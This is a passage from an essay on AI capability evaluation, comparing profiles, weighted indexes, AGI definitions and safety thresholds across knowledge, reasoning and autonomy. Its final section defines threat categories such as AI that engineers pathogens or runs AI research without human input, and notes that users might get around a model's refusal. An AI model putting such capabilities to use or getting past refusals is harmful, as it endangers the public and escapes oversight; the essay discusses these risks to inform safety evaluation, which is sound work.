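The repeated layers did better than the 36-layer model at mathematics but not on common-sense questions. Allowing up to seven repetitions improved mathematics slightly further, while common-sense accuracy fell to 49.8 per cent. The extra memory is less convincing as a remedy, because the other two versions that had it scored below 50.1 per cent on common sense. Frey and colleagues caution that their models had only about 200 million parameters and that they did not measure accuracy in mathematics.

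*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) separates knowledge from reasoning most clearly, although its test models were even smaller, with 1 to 40 million parameters. The researchers measured how many bits of factual information each model could store. Using the layers four times left this capacity almost unchanged but improved accuracy on a task that required models to manipulate what they knew. ADeLe's profiles of much larger models also suggest that knowledge and reasoning are separable, since distillation seemed to pass on reasoning better than knowledge.

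None of these experiments measured how long a task a model could finish. The closest equivalent for autonomy is the comparison of harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning. The model's parameters were the same in both, so better recall of facts cannot explain the gain. A more direct experiment would be to train a model to notice and repair its mistakes on long tasks, then check whether its scores on SimpleQA and on short reasoning problems changed.

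## Combining the measurements into profiles, indexes and safety thresholds

An evaluator with separate scores for knowledge, reasoning and autonomy can list them side by side as a profile, combine them into a weighted average, or set a minimum that the model has to reach on each one. The choice can decide which model looks better. Suppose two models have these scores out of 100:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Autonomy |
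|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With equal weights, model A averages 63 and model B averages 60. If autonomy counts for 60 per cent and knowledge and reasoning for 20 per cent each, A drops to 50 and B stays at 60. As long as knowledge and reasoning have equal weights, B leads whenever autonomy counts for more than 40 per cent. If a model needed at least 50 on every score, B would pass and A would fail. The order would be the same under any weights only if one model led on all three scores.

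A test's influence on an index depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight. If every model scored between 88 and 90 on knowledge and between 20 and 80 on autonomy, autonomy would decide most rankings even with equal weights. A time horizon has no maximum, so the evaluator must convert it to a score before including it. Going from four hours to eight could count as much as going from two to four, or twice as much, depending on the conversion.

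Published rankings are also sensitive to the choice of weights. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, recalculated its ranking with weights that favoured general, professional or reasoning tasks. Of 304 models, 197 had ranks that varied by at least 10 places, and 23 per cent had ranks that varied by at least 20. The researchers take this as evidence that the benchmark measures distinct capabilities, since reweighting would change little if all the scores rose and fell together. But in such a long list, models ten places apart may have almost the same total. In *Dual Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, weighting four domains equally instead of weighting every item equally moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second, while GPT-6 Astra stayed first.

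### Ten domains in a definition of AGI

The best-known profile based on human intelligence research comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
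| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total does not show that it earned full marks in two domains and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and keep it, such as an address that a user mentioned earlier in the day. Models can partly make up for this weakness by rereading long records of past work, but the researchers consider that inefficient and unworkable for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

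The ten domains do not match the three capabilities. Knowledge falls under both general knowledge and memory retrieval, which includes avoiding made-up answers, where GPT-5 got none of the 4 points. Planning is worth only 1 point, and no domain covers carrying out a long task, so a model could progress from ten-minute tasks to week-long ones with little direct effect on its score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not say whether a system that performs only when prompted is good enough, which also leaves open whether initiative is required.

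In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The next month, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. It found strong results for the model in mathematics, computer use and other areas, but no direct evaluation on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed. It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked it.

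### Objections to human categories and equal weights

The main objection to the categories is that a test may measure an ability in people without measuring the same ability in a model. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory, but a model might repeat the list and fail every other working memory task. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising evaluators to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the answers. This helps with memorisation, but it does not show that the human categories fit models. When Ilić and Gignac looked for four of these abilities in the scores of 591 models, the expected factors did not appear.

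A better defence is that psychologists drew up the categories before anyone applied them to AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that this prevents researchers from quietly narrowing the list of categories to whatever a new system does well. But this protects only the list, because the researchers who adapted the theory to AI chose the tests and weights themselves.

The domains also overlap. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. They conclude that GPT-5's remaining losses in reasoning probably come mostly from poor perception. If so, poor perception lowers the model's scores for visual processing, reasoning and working memory, which includes visual tasks. Weighting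 the domains equally therefore does not guarantee that the underlying abilities count equally.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 came from the visual and auditory domains, and only one from general knowledge. If an evaluator who needed a text-only assistant dropped the visual and auditory domains, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 59 per cent and GPT-4's from 27 to 34.

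An average also lets strengths cancel out a complete failure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which lowers GPT-4 from 27 per cent to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 per cent to 24. The 58 per cent is GPT-5's total in an earlier version of the scores.

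The objection is sound, but the new figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. For the domain scores in the table, replacing GPT-5's zero with one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15 per cent, while replacing it with one hundredth gives about 39. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish between those two replacement scores. Raising the zero to 30 per cent would add only 3 points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean to about 54.

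Fourati also argues that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10 and 18 per cent for two versions of the model, are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the underlying point. They say a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

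### An index organised by type of work

Most published indexes use newer and harder tests than these. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories. These are the weights in version 5.0, which it was using in October 2026:

| Category (25% each) | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
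| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

These categories group tests by field of use, and each one mixes the three capabilities. "Knowledge work" includes GDP.pdf, where the model answers from a long document supplied to it, and AA-Briefcase, where it completes office tasks and produces files, so the term does not mean recall. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both test agents that work in a terminal, but the first counts as coding and the second as science.

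Evaluations that allow tools make up 70 per cent of the index. The parts that come closest to measuring knowledge alone make up 15 per cent, with 10 from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 from the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond. The reasoning half of HLE-Diamond makes up another 5 per cent. The last 5 per cent of the "general" category rewards a low hallucination rate, which does not measure knowledge alone. AutomationBench-AA also scores conduct, because an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule while doing it.

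A 2-point gain on the index could therefore come from recalling more facts, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience up 20 points, or from completing more agent tasks, with the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score up 20 points. Even the category scores would not always distinguish better reasoning from better autonomy. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of model designs shows a four-category profile next to each model's total. The profile helps readers choose a model for coding or science, but it doesn't show why a model fails at either.

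The index also changes as models improve. Version 4.0 had different categories, including one for agents. The Decoder reported on its release that the highest score was 50, down from 73 in the previous version. The new tests were harder, so the drop did not mean that models had got worse. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published weights for version 4.1 that gave GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience a combined 30 per cent. Version 5.0 drops GPQA and gives HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience 25 per cent.

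### Levels and human percentiles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on levels from 1 to 5 in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The nine domains, each with its own scale, include language, problem solving, vision, and "knowledge, learning and memory", but autonomy is not a separate domain.

Some of the individual scales are small indexes. The language scale covers grammar, meaning, reasoning, learning and access to knowledge. The OECD places advanced language models at about level 3 on this scale, although it says they excel at accessing knowledge and struggle with reasoning. On the social interaction scale, ChatGPT 4o and Sony's AIBO robot are both at level 2 for different reasons. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. The OECD describes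 the indicators as a beta version, and ratings of ChatGPT 4o are of little use for judging current systems.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. People and AI systems would take the same unpublished tests, with the same instructions and tools. For each of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, the profile would show the percentage of people that the system outperforms. Reasoning is a separate faculty, but world knowledge is part of memory, as are abilities such as remembering to do something at the right moment. That ability and planning both contribute to autonomy, so a weakness in autonomy could be spread over several scores.

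The framework uses a minimum rule, under which a system passes only if it exceeds the human median on all ten faculties. This is stricter than it sounds, because if the faculties were independent in people, only about one person in 1,000 would pass (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Human abilities correlate, so the real share would be larger, but a system that passed would still be more consistent than a typical adult. Percentiles also stop rising once a system beats everyone in the sample, so they cannot measure further progress in areas such as factual recall, where models already know far more than most people.

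The framework's profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking. In March 2026, Google launched a competition to build the evaluations the framework needs.

### The case for a single number

Profiles make it hard to follow progress over many years, because models from different periods have rarely taken the same tests. A single scale can link their results, and it loses less information than the uneven profiles might suggest. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, explained most of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with the most results. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so one number summarises their scores fairly well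 and helps predict school results and job performance. Scores on AI benchmarks correlate in much the same way.

This kind of index is also more stable than a weighted average of the latest tests. It estimates how hard each benchmark is, so switching to harder tests doesn't have to lower every model's score, as it did when Artificial Analysis changed versions. This is a strong argument for using such an index to rank models in general or to see whether they are improving.

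The essay is much more sceptical about the size of the gaps between models. The index uses an S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into capability. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would give different gaps. The broad picture would stay the same, since models' scores on the index correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order. But a claim that one release was twice as big an advance as another depends partly on the choice of curve.

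A single number also gives the least accurate predictions for the specialised models that differ most from the general pattern. Someone choosing an all-purpose assistant can often accept that error, but it matters more when one unusual strength makes a model dangerous.

### Why safety thresholds need the separate capabilities

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government would require extra precautions. Different dangers call for different thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues define several risky kinds of AI separately from AGI and note that they could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. "Recursive AI" could carry out the whole AI research and development process without human input and create much more advanced systems.

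The AGI score is not designed to detect specialist expertise or autonomy. Its general knowledge domain covers what most well-educated people have learned, so expertise in virology would add almost nothing to the score. The score also barely covers autonomy, so a model could become able to run research projects alone without gaining many points.

A closed-book biology test would measure only part of what Pandemic AI requires. Producing a pathogen also takes reasoning, such as working out why an experiment failed, and a lot of practical work. But a person with a laboratory could do the practical work and use the model as an adviser, so low autonomy would not make a knowledgeable model safe. Recursive AI, by definition, works without human help, so it requires autonomy.

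Models A and B from the start of this section show how thresholds can depend on different combinations. Suppose that the scores came from tests in the relevant fields and that experts had set these two thresholds:

| Imaginary threshold | Scores required | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising people on hazardous biology | Knowledge 80, reasoning 65 | Reaches it | Falls short |
| Carrying out AI research alone | Reasoning 55, autonomy 55 | Falls short | Reaches it |

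Each model needs precautions against a different danger. Their average scores of 63 and 60 would not show this, and a single cutoff at 62 would miss model B.

A safety threshold that requires a minimum score on each of several tests can miss a dangerous model, because one low score is enough to make the model look safe. The same rule is cautious when used to decide whether a system is AGI, since a low score then only withholds the label. Suppose a model has all three capabilities that a threshold requires, but each test has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly giving it a failing score. If the errors are independent, the model will pass all three tests only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so the evaluator will miss the danger in more than a quarter of cases. Evaluators should therefore set the required scores below the levels at which experts expect real harm. They also need to distinguish a model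 that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it but refuses to provide it, because a user might get around the refusal.

Evaluators can avoid guessing how the capabilities combine by testing the whole dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it. Burnell and colleagues recommend such tests for deployment decisions. The separate scores are still useful because evaluators can use them to see what might push a model over a threshold. Model A needs only 25 more points of autonomy to reach the AI research threshold, and a better harness might provide them without further training. Model B's knowledge score is 20 points too low for the biology threshold, and access to a search engine might close much of that gap.
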